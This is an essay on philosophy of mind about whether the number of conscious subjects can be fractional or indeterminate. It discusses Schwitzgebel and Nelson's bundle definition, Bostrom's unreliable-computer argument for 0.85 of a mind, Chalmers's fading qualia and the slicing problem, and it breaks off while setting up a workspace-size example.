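# How to represent fractional or indeterminate numbers of minds

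## What it means to count conscious subjects

A conscious subject, in the loosest sense, is anything that has experiences, such as a person reading or a dog in pain. People who count conscious subjects nearly always assume the answer is a whole number. On that assumption, a seminar room could hold no subjects, or two, or twenty-three, but not 9.382. As Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) observe in *Counting subjects*, we normally make the stricter assumption that there is exactly one conscious individual per animal.

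In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson argue that a count of subjects can be a fraction or can have no single correct value. Their manuscript dates from May 2025, and Schwitzgebel's publication list gives the finished article as *Philosophical Psychology* 39 (2026), pages 847–867. If they are right, anyone recording such a count needs to know whether to write a decimal, a range, a set of candidates, or something with more structure.

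Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, argues against Discrete Countability, the assumption that the number of conscious subjects in any region of space and time is always a whole number, setting aside marginal cases at the region's edges. The shy student is a marginal case because he is one whole subject who is partly in the room. The disputed cases are those in which the whole system is well inside the room and the count still isn't a whole number.

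Much of the inspiration comes from Daniel Dennett. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), discussing split-brain patients and multiple personality, Dennett complained that people cling to "the myth of selves as brain-pearls, particular, concrete, countable things" and will not consider "quasi-selves, semi-selves, transitional selves". In his own theory, no single place in the brain assembles the official version of experience; at any moment, many fragments of narrative exist in different places, at different stages of editing. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *New in Draft*, recalls that he thought of the brain-pearls remark when the journal invited him to write for an issue in Dennett's memory, and that he then contacted Nelson to generalize it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson believe Dennett would have agreed that the number of subjects can be indeterminate. They also acknowledge that Dennett came to call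 himself an illusionist about consciousness, and that on one reading of that position the number of conscious subjects is always exactly zero.

### Unity, and the bundle definition

To count conscious subjects, we need to say what counts as one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson develop their unit from an example in Proust. As Marcel sips tea with cake crumbs in it, he feels the warmth of the tea, tastes the cake and remembers his days in the town of Combray. He has these experiences together, in one field of consciousness, and philosophers call this relation between them phenomenal unity. Marcel's feeling of warmth and a stranger's simultaneous headache across the street lack this unity because nobody experiences both together.

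Philosophers disagree about what makes experiences unified. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) develop a top-down account, on which the warmth and the taste are unified because both are parts of one larger experience. Barry Dainton works from the bottom up, starting with a basic relation between experiences, "co-consciousness", that can't be analyzed further. Schwitzgebel and Nelson take neither side. They need to assume only that two experiences can belong to the same field or to different ones.

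A conscious subject, in their sense, is a maximal bundle of unified experiences. Each experience can be drawn as a dot, with a line between any two that are unified. A subject is then a group of dots in which every pair is joined, and to which no other dot can be added without leaving some pair unjoined. If A, B and C are all joined to one another and D is joined to none of them, there are two subjects, one containing A, B and C and the other containing only D. A and B alone are not a third subject, because C can still be added to them.

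Ordinary counting depends on each dot and each line in the picture being definitely present or definitely absent. The lines must also be transitive, so if A has a line to B and B has one to C, then A has one to C. When these conditions hold, the dots fall into separate clusters, and the number of clusters is a whole number. If it is unsettled whether the only dot is there at all, the case lies somewhere between no subject and one. If all the dots are present but some of the lines are doubtful, the case lies between one subject and several. If transitivity fails, two clusters can overlap and share an experience.

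Representing experiences as separate dots is a convenience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson remark that when they attend to their own experience, there seems to be no one right way to divide it, and some philosophers hold that a unified field is always a single experience. The definition can still work, because it needs a fact about whether parts of experience go together, and how finely one divides them matters less.

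Tim Bayne's "unity thesis", as Masrour sets it out in *Unity Mereology and Connectivity*, is that necessarily all the experiences a subject has at one time are unified, so that a single total conscious state includes them all. On the bundle definition this is true by stipulation, since experiences that are not unified do not belong to one subject. (*On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) goes further and argues that every plausible definition of "subject" makes the thesis trivial.) Read this way, the thesis cannot settle how many bundles there are, or whether experiences always divide cleanly into bundles. Bayne's case for a more substantial thesis, in the chapter *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, draws largely on introspection by human beings with fairly ordinary brains, which is decent evidence about them but much weaker evidence about an octopus or a machine.

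### Why not count bodies, persons or selves?

The bundle is a strange thing to call a subject, because it has no body, character or past and includes no mental processes outside consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Nelson choose this sense of the word because it makes their case hardest to argue, and they do not claim that it is the best one.

Richer notions of a subject make it easier to argue that subjects don't always come in whole numbers. Bodies can overlap, as in conjoined twins with two heads on one trunk, and few people would be surprised that such a pair isn't a clear whole number of organisms. If a subject is something that lasts through time, held together by memory, it can split, merge or slowly turn into someone else, and Derek Parfit made such cases famous in the 1980s. If nonconscious processing counts as part of the subject, two machine subjects could overlap by sharing some of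 it. A sceptic can grant all this and still insist that experience itself is private and all-or-nothing. Under the narrow definition, the dispute is about that claim. Schwitzgebel and Nelson conjecture, plausibly, that if whole numbers fail there, they also fail for most other senses of "subject".

The definition also partly avoids a different puzzle about counting. According to *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, a physicalist will find it hard to avoid the absurd result that many conscious subjects, with more or less your experiences, exist where you are now. In one version of the puzzle, the extra subjects are conscious parts of a conscious body. Counting bundles helps because overlapping lumps of matter that share the very same experiences yield only one bundle. But someone might reply that each lump has its own copy of the experiences.

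The definition leaves open how bundles relate to people. Two bundles might exist in one body and even cooperate as a single person. If you are now tasting cake, a bundle near you includes that taste. That bundle may be you, a part of you, or a process in you. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say only that it is certainly not somebody else.

### Intermediate and indeterminate

A whole-number count can go wrong in two different ways. First, the number may be intermediate, meaning that it has a definite value between whole numbers. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's example is a system that amounts to exactly 0.3589 of a subject. Nothing about that case is vague, so an answer of 0.36 would be slightly wrong, just as it would be for a tank that is 35.89 per cent full.

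The number may instead be indeterminate, meaning that no single value is determinately correct. The usual comparison is baldness. In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false that experience is present*, Schwitzgebel (2023) contrasts it with the property of being exactly equal to 4. Every number either equals 4 or doesn't, and 3.999 doesn't. But a man with thinning hair may be neither determinately bald nor determinately not bald, and we need not suppose that he is 0.4 of a bald man. Similarly, a system might be neither determinately zero subjects nor determinately one, without having some third value instead.

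Indeterminacy in this sense is different from ignorance. If a locked room holds either two or three people and nobody has looked inside, the number is unknown but definite. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think all vagueness is like that, so on their view "bald" has an exact border that we cannot find. Schwitzgebel asks readers who hold this view to translate his question into whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like being in the lowest orbital of a hydrogen atom, which an electron either is or isn't in, quantum superposition aside.

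Schwitzgebel and Nelson report that, in conversation, philosophers accept indeterminate numbers of subjects more readily than fractional ones. Schwitzgebel and Nelson have some sympathy with this preference, because it is not obvious what could make a system 0.8 of a subject and not some other fraction. Their official claim is therefore that the count can be indeterminate *or* something other than a whole number. They add that they have never seen a well-developed naturalistic argument against fractional subjects. The lack of such an argument gives little reason to believe in fractional subjects, but it is a fair reason not to rule them out before looking at cases.

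Of the several ways to record a count of conscious subjects, four matter most. A real-valued representation gives the count as a single decimal number, such as 0.85. The open interval (0,1) indicates only that the count is strictly between zero and one. The set of possibilities {0,1} indicates that it is indeterminate whether the count is zero or one, and excludes any value between them. A vector, or a related structure such as a region or a network, uses several numbers or relations when a case departs from a whole number in several independent ways.

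### The argument from gradual change

Schwitzgebel and Nelson's main argument that some real or possible system needs such a record starts from slow physical change. A system without a brain changes by tiny steps until it plainly has one and seems conscious. A fertilized egg growing into a newborn is one example, and a simple artificial intelligence growing into an extraordinarily sophisticated one may be another. The series can be inspected at any time scale, however fine. In a different series, which Luke Roelofs describes in *Combining Minds* (2019), two separate conscious brains are joined one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject.

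Only four things can happen to the count. It may stay at zero throughout, or stay at some number above zero. It may change suddenly at an exact step, or change gradually through a stretch where it is intermediate or indeterminate.

Radical panpsychists can say that the count never changes. They hold that experience is present in every basic particle and every combination of particles, so the brainless starting point was already a subject. Roelofs accepts this for both series. The view implies a vast number of subjects. By Schwitzgebel's estimate, if every scattered collection of the universe's 10<sup>80</sup> or so particles is conscious, each particle in your body takes part in something like 10 to the power of 10<sup>79</sup> conscious systems. Most panpsychists want far fewer subjects than that. A panpsychist who thinks that electrons and people are conscious and rocks are not must still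 say whether the change between the rock and the person is sudden or gradual.

Radical eliminativists, who deny that consciousness exists, hold that there are never any subjects. Schwitzgebel argues that many so-called eliminativists are milder and reject only a loaded philosophical notion of consciousness as something immaterial or infallible. They can still accept that people have some ordinary psychological property when they feel pain and lack it in dreamless sleep. The same question about gradual change then arises for that property.

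Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume, without refuting either extreme, that neither covers every gradual series. The remaining possibilities are a sudden change and a gradual one.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that a sudden change, or saltation, would be very surprising. Lizards of one genus would be subjects while lizards of a very slightly less sophisticated genus were not. A developing brain would become a subject at an exact nanosecond. In the brain-joining series, adding one connection to a huge number of others would turn two subjects into one. Defenders of saltation can point out that nature contains sudden changes, such as water freezing at 0°C or an overloaded beam snapping. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that, quantum cases aside, even these transitions show intermediate states on close enough inspection.

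They also point out that a defender of whole numbers must claim that every possible series contains only exact jumps, so a single series with one unclear moment would defeat the view. They know of no published argument for a claim this broad within a scientific and naturalistic framework. Several philosophers argue against borderline consciousness, often because they find it inconceivable, but it is unclear whether those arguments apply to a definite fraction.

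I think most naturalists would grant that this puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it is weaker than a proof. A tiny physical difference could in principle make a large difference to experience if the laws connecting the two contained a threshold. The argument makes such thresholds look arbitrary without showing that they are impossible. It also doesn't determine which representation to use, because gradual change is compatible with a decimal, an interval or a set. Schwitzgebel's 2023 version, which was about consciousness alone, offered only indeterminacy as the alternative to a jump, while the joint paper also allows definite fractions.

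### Theories of consciousness with graded foundations

How surprising a sharp change would be depends on what consciousness is based on. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume a broad naturalism, on which human beings are conscious because of something about the complex structure and composition of their bodies and brains. Materialists and many dualists can accept this. They then examine whether the basis proposed by each leading theory can be partly present or can overlap.

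Global workspace theory describes a mind as made of specialized processes that work largely on their own, such as those that decode speech or guide the fingers. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that makes it available to many of these processes at once. For example, the sound of a car horn stays in the auditory system unless you attend to it, in which case you can report it, remember it and plan around it. Schwitzgebel (2026) explains in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* that entry is all-or-nothing in Stanislas Dehaene's version of the theory, so a process either "ignites" and reaches every available downstream process or falls short of consciousness. If there is one workspace and ignition is complete, one would expect neat, whole subjects.

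In 2024 Schwitzgebel described global workspace theory as committed by its architecture to neat bundles, but his later paper with Nelson treats it as open to messy cases. The later reading seems better, because complete ignition is a contested finding about human brains, and other systems could be designed differently. It is unclear whether information is global enough if it reaches 85 per cent of the downstream processes, or 51.578103 per cent. Now suppose the downstream processes form two clusters, one with members A1 to A3 and the other with B1 to B4. Some information reaches all seven, some reaches only the first cluster, and some reaches only A1 and B3. This could be described as a single subject with patchy access to its own information, or as two subjects that share some of theirs, and the theory does not specify where the first description stops applying and the second starts. In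 *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel argues that no compelling architectural reason requires the designer of an artificial system to send information either to every process or to none.

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a further representation, of the right sort, of that state. In a typical vertebrate, a single higher-order system may do all this monitoring. But two such systems could monitor partly overlapping sets of states, while being partly integrated with each other and guiding different behavior. An objection specific to these theories is that some versions give the higher-order state a first-person content, roughly "I, myself, am seeing red", which seems to presuppose exactly one "I". Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the content could be indeterminate between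 "I, myself" and "we, ourselves". It could also be false, since a system may represent itself as one subject without being one.

Dennett's "fame in the brain" view fits their thesis most easily. It holds that a process is conscious to the extent that it influences the brain's other processes. A sharp pain in the toe changes what you say, how you walk and what you decide to do next, while a flicker at the edge of vision may only draw a glance. This influence comes in degrees, and a process can strongly affect one group of processes while having no effect on another.

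Schwitzgebel's 2024 post turns this into a toy model of a million people, each with a number and a current state, and each able to represent the states of ten others. A person's fame score is the number of others who represent them, so it can be anything from zero to 999,999. This part of the model concerns whether a process is conscious at all. A second version, with two million people, concerns the number of subjects. If the first million can represent only one another, and likewise the second million, there are two closed circles of fame and, by analogy, two subjects. If anyone can represent anyone, there is one circle and one subject.

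If the rule instead lets each person represent anyone whose number is within a million of their own, person 1 can reach persons up to 1,000,001, person 2 can reach one further, and so on. Counting each distinct circle as a subject then gives about two million subjects, compared with two for the closed circles, though the new rule requires only about one and a half times as many possible connections. Neighboring "subjects" might also have exactly the same experiences forever, if the one person who separates their circles never becomes famous. Schwitzgebel concludes that one, two and two million are all poor answers. The model also makes counting easier than it may be in a real brain, because it starts with two million separate people, while the brain's processes may be more like eddies in a stream.

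Other proposed bases of consciousness also come in degrees. Some theorists propose flexible learning, or the ability to link two events across a gap in time, but learning can be more or less flexible and the gap can be longer or shorter. Integrated information theory is the exception, since its mathematics always yields a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson count this against the theory, because it means a tiny structural difference can change the number of subjects by an arbitrarily large amount.

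## A computer with unreliable parts, and 0.85 of a mind

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a computer with slightly random parts that, by luck, runs a mind's program without error. He argues that such a run could produce 0.85 of a mind. His argument starts from the idea that copying a mind makes a second one. If so, something must be true of the system while the copying is half done, and a single machine can be in a similar halfway condition without any copying. Schwitzgebel and Nelson later listed Bostrom's paper among views similar to their own.

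### Two identical brains

Suppose two brains are identical down to the last molecule and go through the same conscious state. Either brain would support an experience on its own. When both exist, there may be two experiences that feel exactly alike, or only one experience with two physical bases. Bostrom calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He sets aside whether there are two persons, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two persons might share a single experience.

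A physicalist may suspect that this dispute is only about words, because both sides agree on where all the atoms are. Bostrom replies that the choice is substantive because it has consequences for ethics and for evidence.

Bostrom's ethical argument starts with someone who is thinking of copying a brain in severe pain. Under Duplication, the copy adds another severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make it. Under Unification, it adds no pain, so someone who cares only about pleasure and suffering has no reason to object. Torture would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case chance processes will, with probability one, produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone does. If Unification were true in such a universe, nobody could ever cause pain or pleasure. Bostrom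 finds it much more plausible that our actions affect which experiences exist.

This argument relies on inferring the number of experiences from their moral weight, and some people reject the link between the two. *Replication Ethics* (2017) describes an intuition of "replication futility", which holds that once a computer has run an emulation of Alice's whole life, running it again adds no value to the universe, not even for Alice. Someone can believe this and still grant that the second run contains a distinct set of experiences. For them, the fact that a copy does no moral harm is no evidence that it has no experiences. The intuition is easier to share when Alice's life is happy than when it consists of torture.

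The argument from evidence doesn't depend on value. In an infinite universe, almost any temperature reading for the cosmic background radiation will occur somewhere, because instruments fail and brains malfunction. If the true temperature is 2.7 kelvin, nearly everyone who measures it gets 2.7, and a few get 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is evidence that the true temperature is 2.7 because such readings are far more common if it is. Under Unification, each exact experience exists only once, however many brains have it. The experience of reading 3.1 would then be as common as the experience of reading 2.7, whatever the true temperature, so our observations would no longer count as evidence in the usual way. A defender of Unification could look for another account of how observations count as evidence, but Bostrom expects any alternative to be less natural.

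Bostrom also appeals to intuition. Under Unification, your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain in space or time ever has, and stop at 10:34, when its states again match those of other brains. The only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find was Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap small matching parts between them until all the matter has changed places. Zuboff's thought seems to be that you never cross the table at any one step, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about personal identity. Duplication implies that there are two streams of experience throughout, one for each brain, whether we say the brains moved or only their matter did.

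### Splitting one computer into two

To work out when the second experience begins, Bostrom switches from brains to computers. He assumes a weak form of computationalism, on which a powerful enough digital computer running the right program would in fact have experiences. The program simulates a mind and the virtual world around it, so two copies with the same starting conditions go through identical states in lockstep. The hardware is copper wire, and Bostrom divides each wire in four steps.

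1. Signals pass along an ordinary wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane that runs along the wire's axis and separates an upper half from a lower half. No current happens to cross it.
3. A thin sheet of insulation takes the place of the imaginary plane.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the halves far apart, adjusting the power supply so that each resulting computer has the original current and voltage.

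The same treatment works for memory registers and logic gates, the components that combine 1s and 0s according to fixed rules. At the end, two computers run the same program, and if Duplication is true, there are two streams of experience where there was one. Imagining a plane can't have created the second stream, and moving the halves apart can't have either, because they already worked independently by then. So the duplication happens when the insulation goes in.

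Inserting the sheet changes what *would* happen under other conditions. Without the sheet, if the upper half of the wire were blocked, current would flow around the blockage through the lower half, so the two halves can't carry out separate computations. With the sheet in place, different inputs to the two halves would lead to different results in each. Bostrom concludes that something like this pattern of dependence is crucial to how many minds there are. He notes that Colin Klein's account, which appeals to the dispositions of parts instead of to what would have happened, puts the duplication at the same step.

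*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, describes some philosophers' worry that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Bostrom's wire illustrates the worry, because no current crosses the middle before or after the insulating sheet goes in. The survey also raises the question of whether the insulator is needed, since the upper and lower halves seem to go through the right states without it. Anyone who says it isn't must accept that there were two minds from the start, and will struggle to stop at two, because there are many places to draw an imaginary dividing plane. Bostrom's appeal to what could have happened avoids this multiplication of minds, which gives computationalists a good reason to accept it.

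### Copying a fragment, and copying the whole to a degree

The insulation need not go in all at once, and Bostrom shows that the halfway condition differs according to how it is done.

One method is to separate the circuitry piece by piece. Suppose we replace each logic gate with two parallel gates whose outputs merge before they reach the next pair. This creates no second mind, because a single gate is far too simple to support experience, and the circuit would still perform the same computation if one gate in a pair came loose. We then lengthen the separate stretches so that two gates in a row run in parallel before the signals merge, then many gates, and for longer periods. Eventually a stretch is large and lasting enough that it would have produced some experience on its own, and that fragment of the experience then exists twice. Longer stretches duplicate larger fragments, until there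 are two complete streams of experience.

Each duplicated fragment is fully duplicated. In terms of bundles of experience, the halfway system contains one subject with the whole experience and a second whose experience is briefer or poorer, so the count is still a whole number. Bostrom finds nothing especially problematic here and says no new criterion is needed. But he still relies on an existing criterion for how much circuitry it takes to produce any experience at all. There is unlikely to be an exact threshold, so the count may be unclear when the first fragment appears.

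The piecemeal case also bears on a puzzle in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013), about a computer that performs every computation twice for reliability. If all duplicate simulations count separately, this one machine seems to contain two observers. On Bostrom's approach, the number of streams of experience depends on when the machine combines the duplicate results. It has one stream if it merges them after every elementary operation, and two if it completes two independent runs and compares them at the end.

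The other method puts an extremely thin sheet through the whole computer at once and slowly thickens it. Bostrom models a leaky sheet as a set of random devices, each of which lets a signal cross with probability P. The insulation is effectively absent when P is 1 and perfect when P is 0. If the devices settle before the run and stay fixed, or switch only a few times, some stretches of circuitry are insulated for a while and the rest are not, so the result is again fragments.

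If the devices switch constantly and P is high, signals keep crossing between the halves, and there is a single mind. But given enough runs, every device will eventually happen to block every signal throughout a run. The halves then behave exactly as if they were insulated, though only by an enormous coincidence. One could say that there were two minds during that run, or object that a system must be reliable to some degree before it implements a computation, and that a series of accidents merely mimics one. If so, duplication seems to come in degrees, because reliability does. The degree to which the entire experience has a duplicate then varies, rather than the size of the duplicated part. Bostrom asks whether we should say that there are, say, 1.78 experiences, or that it is indeterminate whether there is one or two.

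### A lucky run on an unreliable machine

Rejecting Duplication would not remove this puzzle, because Bostrom's unreliable computer raises the same puzzle for a single machine.

An AND-gate has two inputs and should output 1 if both are 1, and otherwise 0. Bostrom first imagines a gate that follows this rule 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picks its output at random. A computer built from such gates will nearly always make an error somewhere in a complex program, but very rarely it will go through exactly the states that a perfect computer would. Bostrom distinguishes three ways this could happen.

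In the simplest case, each gate has a reliable, deterministic core and a device that can disable it at random, but none of these devices disables its gate during this run. Every part works as it should, so the machine really implements the program, and there is one mind.

Alternatively, some cores are disabled, but their random outputs happen to be correct. For any single gate this is not unlikely, since a random choice between 0 and 1 is right half the time. Bostrom, following Klein, judges that the machine did not implement the program in this case, because the relevant dispositions were switched off and a chance process only mimicked it. This verdict seems too sweeping if only one gate in a billion failed and its output happened to be correct. By his own reasoning about fragments, long stretches of the run in which every gate worked should still count as genuine computation.

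The last case matters most, because it has no sound core to disable. Each gate is intrinsically probabilistic. Given two 1s, it outputs 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 0. Given any other pair of inputs, it outputs 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 1. Memory cells and wires can be random in the same way. On a lucky run, every part does what a deterministic part would have done. It makes no sense to ask whether a gate followed its rule or merely got lucky, because its only rule is probabilistic.

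Bostrom then considers a series of such machines, all on perfect runs, with parts that range from fully deterministic to fully random. The program is definitely implemented if the parts are fully deterministic, and definitely not if their outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. Machines with almost deterministic parts must also count as implementing their programs, since real computers have parts like these. We can't say that a machine in the middle of the series produces a smaller fragment of the experience, because every part is equally unreliable and there is no reason to pick one fragment over another. A sharp cutoff would mean that an infinitesimal increase in randomness could eliminate an entire mind, which Bostrom finds implausible. He concludes that experience itself must come in degrees, and that the degree varies smoothly with how deterministic the parts are.

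These degrees can be understood as amounts of experience. A moderately random machine might then produce 0.85 of a mind, or 0.85 of a stream of experience. If such amounts can be added, several machines running the same program could produce a total above one. In the partly insulated computer, the amount can likewise lie between one mind and two, because each pair of half-separated components acts like one larger component that randomly treats its inputs separately or pools them.

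### What the 0.85 measures

Bostrom's 0.85 is the amount of experience in a perfect run, one in which every operation is correct, and not the probability that such a run occurs. If a run consists of 1,000 independent operations, each with a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the probability that it is perfect is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004, which is roughly one run in 23,000.

If the fraction of a mind were the same as the probability of a perfect run, making a program longer would shrink the fraction towards zero. Suppose a machine's parts make one error in a billion operations, and a program needs a trillion operations. The chance of a perfect run is practically zero, yet the parts are almost perfectly deterministic, and Bostrom would say that a perfect run on this machine contains almost a whole mind. The fraction is not an expected count either. The expected count would be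 0.85 if there were an 85 per cent chance of one whole mind and a 15 per cent chance of none, but in Bostrom's example we can know everything about the run and still get 0.85.

Bostrom gives no formula for turning reliability into a fraction. He uses 0.85 only as an illustration and doesn't connect it to the 99 per cent gate. He requires the number of minds to be one for complete determinacy and zero for complete randomness, and to change smoothly in between. Many formulas meet these conditions. Let *r* be the probability that a gate gives the correct output, so that *r* is 1 for a perfect gate and 0.5 for a coin toss. Then 2*r* − 1 equals 1 for the perfect gate and 0 for the coin toss, and so do its square and its eighth power. For the 99 per cent gate, these three formulas give 0.98, 0.96 and 0.85, and Bostrom's argument gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

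*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) proposes that the quantity of experience produced by a basic conscious computation equals the largest number of independent implementations of that computation. Because this rule counts implementations, it would need some notion of a partial implementation to yield 0.85.

In Bostrom's example, having less of an experience feels no different from having more of it. The lucky machine goes through the same states as a perfect one, so red looks just as red and pain hurts just as much. He considers calling the varying quantity "intensity" but warns that the word is misleading, since an intense pain feels different from a mild one. A drop from 1 unit of a certain pain to 0.3 units reduces the amount of pain in the same sense as a drop from two subjects having that pain to one. He suggests that if we talk about subjects, we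 should perhaps say that they come in fractions too.

Bostrom gives two answers to the objection that an experience either occurs or doesn't. First, the physical basis changes gradually, so it would be arbitrary for the experience to change abruptly. Second, given Duplication, the existence of an experience was never all-or-nothing, since the same experience can exist in one copy, two copies or more. The second answer is weaker, because being able to have two or three copies of something doesn't show that we can have one and a half.

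In a footnote, Bostrom compares amounts of experience to the lengths of sticks. He says it may always be definitely true or false that a system has experience, but systems that have it can still have more or less of it, just as sticks can be longer or shorter. The comparison makes the idea of a continuous amount clear, but it also exposes an ambiguity, because a stick 0.85 metres long is still one stick. A critic could accept everything Bostrom says about amounts and still insist that the lucky run contains exactly one subject, whose experience has a "size" of 0.85. Bostrom would have to reply that this size measures the number of copies, so that an amount of two just is two experiences and an amount of 0.85 is, in the same sense, fewer than one.

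Bostrom also offers a different reading, on which it is indeterminate whether the machine implements the program. We would then record the case as the set {0,1}, with no determinate value between 0 and 1. He suggests that we could still adopt fractional minds as a refinement of our original concept of a mind, which was too blunt to describe such machines. The refined concept would let us state definite truths about them, and might become useful if people someday build systems for which the fraction matters ethically. On this reading, though, 0.85 would come from our choice among many possible formulas, not from a fact about minds that we had overlooked. The original concept would not determine which formula to choose.

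Bostrom does not rest his case on more familiar examples, such as infants, simpler animals or people drifting into dreamless sleep, because the quality of experience changes in all of them. As a person falls asleep, their thoughts become more fragmented, scarcer and more diffuse, but it is not obvious that the quantity of any particular experience changes too. The unreliable computer is an artificial example because it is designed to hold quality fixed.

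### Fading qualia

If experience could differ in quantity without anyone being able to feel the difference, that would matter for a well-known argument by David Chalmers about "qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers defends a principle of organizational invariance, according to which any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. For the sake of argument, he supposes that this is false and that a silicon robot with exactly his functional organization has no experience. He then imagines watching a basketball game while his neurons are replaced one by one with silicon chips that do the same job.

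If the final robot has no experience, then consciousness must either vanish suddenly at some step or fade gradually. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron could remove a whole field of experience. Chalmers objects that the laws of nature contain no brute jumps like this. If it faded, then Joe, a system halfway through the series, would see only tepid pink where he claims to see bright red, and feel a mild twinge where he complains of a throbbing headache. Joe would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very implausible, so he concludes that the silicon robot is conscious. John Searle had told a similar story in which the patient notices that he is going blind and helplessly hears his own voice report a red object.

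Bostrom points out that the amount of Joe's experience could shrink instead, while its quality stayed the same. Joe would still see bright red and say so truthfully, and there would be no change in quality for him to miss. Bostrom claims only that this possibility undermines one argument for Chalmers's principle, which might be true for other reasons.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, objects that we also need to know what happens at the end of the series. If the quality of experience never changes, the robot has the experience too, and Chalmers's conclusion follows. If the quality stays the same until the last step and then vanishes, the experience disappears suddenly, which Bostrom gives no reason to accept. Chalmers had written that experiences presumably stop being bright before they vanish, since otherwise they would disappear suddenly.

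Chalmers's main complaint about sudden disappearance was that it would require a discontinuity in nature. Bostrom could fairly reply, though he doesn't, that if the amount of bright red has already shrunk almost to nothing, losing the last trace is a tiny change in quantity and not a discontinuity, even though the experience was bright to the end. A more serious problem is that nothing in Bostrom's example explains why Joe should have less experience than anyone else. In the unreliable computer, the amount of experience falls because the parts become less reliable, but Joe's silicon chips are exactly as reliable as the neurons they replace. A person who thinks silicon can't support consciousness would have to explain the reduction separately.

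Mogensen prefers an answer based on vagueness. Suppose that the experience of the basketball game is a particular holistic pattern of *brain* activity. As chips replace neurons, the overall pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether it still counts as activity in a brain. Halfway through the replacement, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience and determinate that he has no other. He therefore has no experience of murky pink to misreport, and there is no particular step at which it is true that the original experience disappears. Mogensen explicitly distinguishes this from Bostrom's view. On some theories of vagueness, the statement that Joe is conscious can become gradually less true, but this is not the same as Joe having a smaller quantity of experience. Bostrom would need a decimal to record Joe's case, while Mogensen would need the set {0,1}.

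### The slicing problem

Bostrom assumes computationalism and concludes that there can be fractional minds, but others take that conclusion as a reason to doubt computationalism. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022), in *The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, describe a computer that runs on water, where a stream represents 1 and no stream represents 0. In its AND-gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output pipe, while a single stream shoots past the cup and drains away. Swapping the drain and the output gives a gate that outputs 1 only when exactly one input is flowing. One can build any digital circuit from these two gates.

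Every pipe and gate is deep enough for a thin sheet to slide in and divide the water lengthwise without interrupting the flow. Pressing a button lowers sheets throughout the machine, splitting it into two complete computers. Food coloring added to one never reaches the other. Pressing the button again lifts the sheets and merges the two computers. The amount of water and machinery stays the same.

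If each running copy of the program has its own experience, as Bostrom believes, pressing the button creates a mind and pressing it again removes that mind. Further slices create more minds, until the streams become too thin to work. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". They expect many people to feel that the total amount of experience should be related to the amount of physical stuff supporting it, and that rich experiences shouldn't be so easy to produce. Someone who thinks it wrong to end a conscious life may also have to worry about pressing the button a second time.

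A computationalist can avoid this result by saying that identical computations share one experience, which amounts to Unification. But suppose we then alter one half slightly. If a second mind appears as soon as there is any difference, or once the difference passes some threshold, then a tiny change can have the same effect as the button. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ask what a fraction of an experience could mean if the second mind appears gradually, and which half would contribute it, since each is a slightly altered version of the other. Unification also has a strange moral consequence. If Alice, Bob and Carol are all suffering in slightly different ways, we could reduce three sufferers to one by making their states identical, perhaps even by making one of them suffer more.

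They discuss Bostrom's unreliable computer and observe that, while he accepts fractional subjects, others may see them as a reason to reject the kind of computationalism that allows them. Campero and colleagues trace the slicing challenge back to Bostrom and classify it among the objections that, if sound, would mean digital consciousness is impossible. Its force depends on the intuition that experience can't be multiplied so easily, which is not strong evidence. Computationalists already believe that the organization of matter is what counts, so they should expect a change in organization to change the number of minds even when the quantity of matter stays the same. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that their opponents can accept the counterintuitive conclusion, and they caution against relying on any single intuitive reaction.

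Their preferred solution is a theory that identifies consciousness with the energy and shape of a physical field, such as the electromagnetic field in a brain. Slicing such a field might leave two centers of awareness, but each would have less energy than the original and so less consciousness, and the total would not grow. A field theorist would still need a continuous quantity, and so decimals, to record how much consciousness each center has, alongside a whole number for how many centers there are.

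## A system that gradually becomes conscious: a number, an interval or a set

In Bostrom's unreliable computer, only the amount of experience varies, whereas a developing brain grows in structure and has no experience at all at an early enough stage. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reduce such a case to a single quantity. They suppose that global workspace theory is true, so that information becomes conscious by entering a workspace that many processes share. They also suppose we know that a workspace of size 1,000 amounts to exactly zero subjects and a workspace of size 2,000 to exactly one subject. They don't specify a unit, but size could be measured by the number of processes the workspace can reach.

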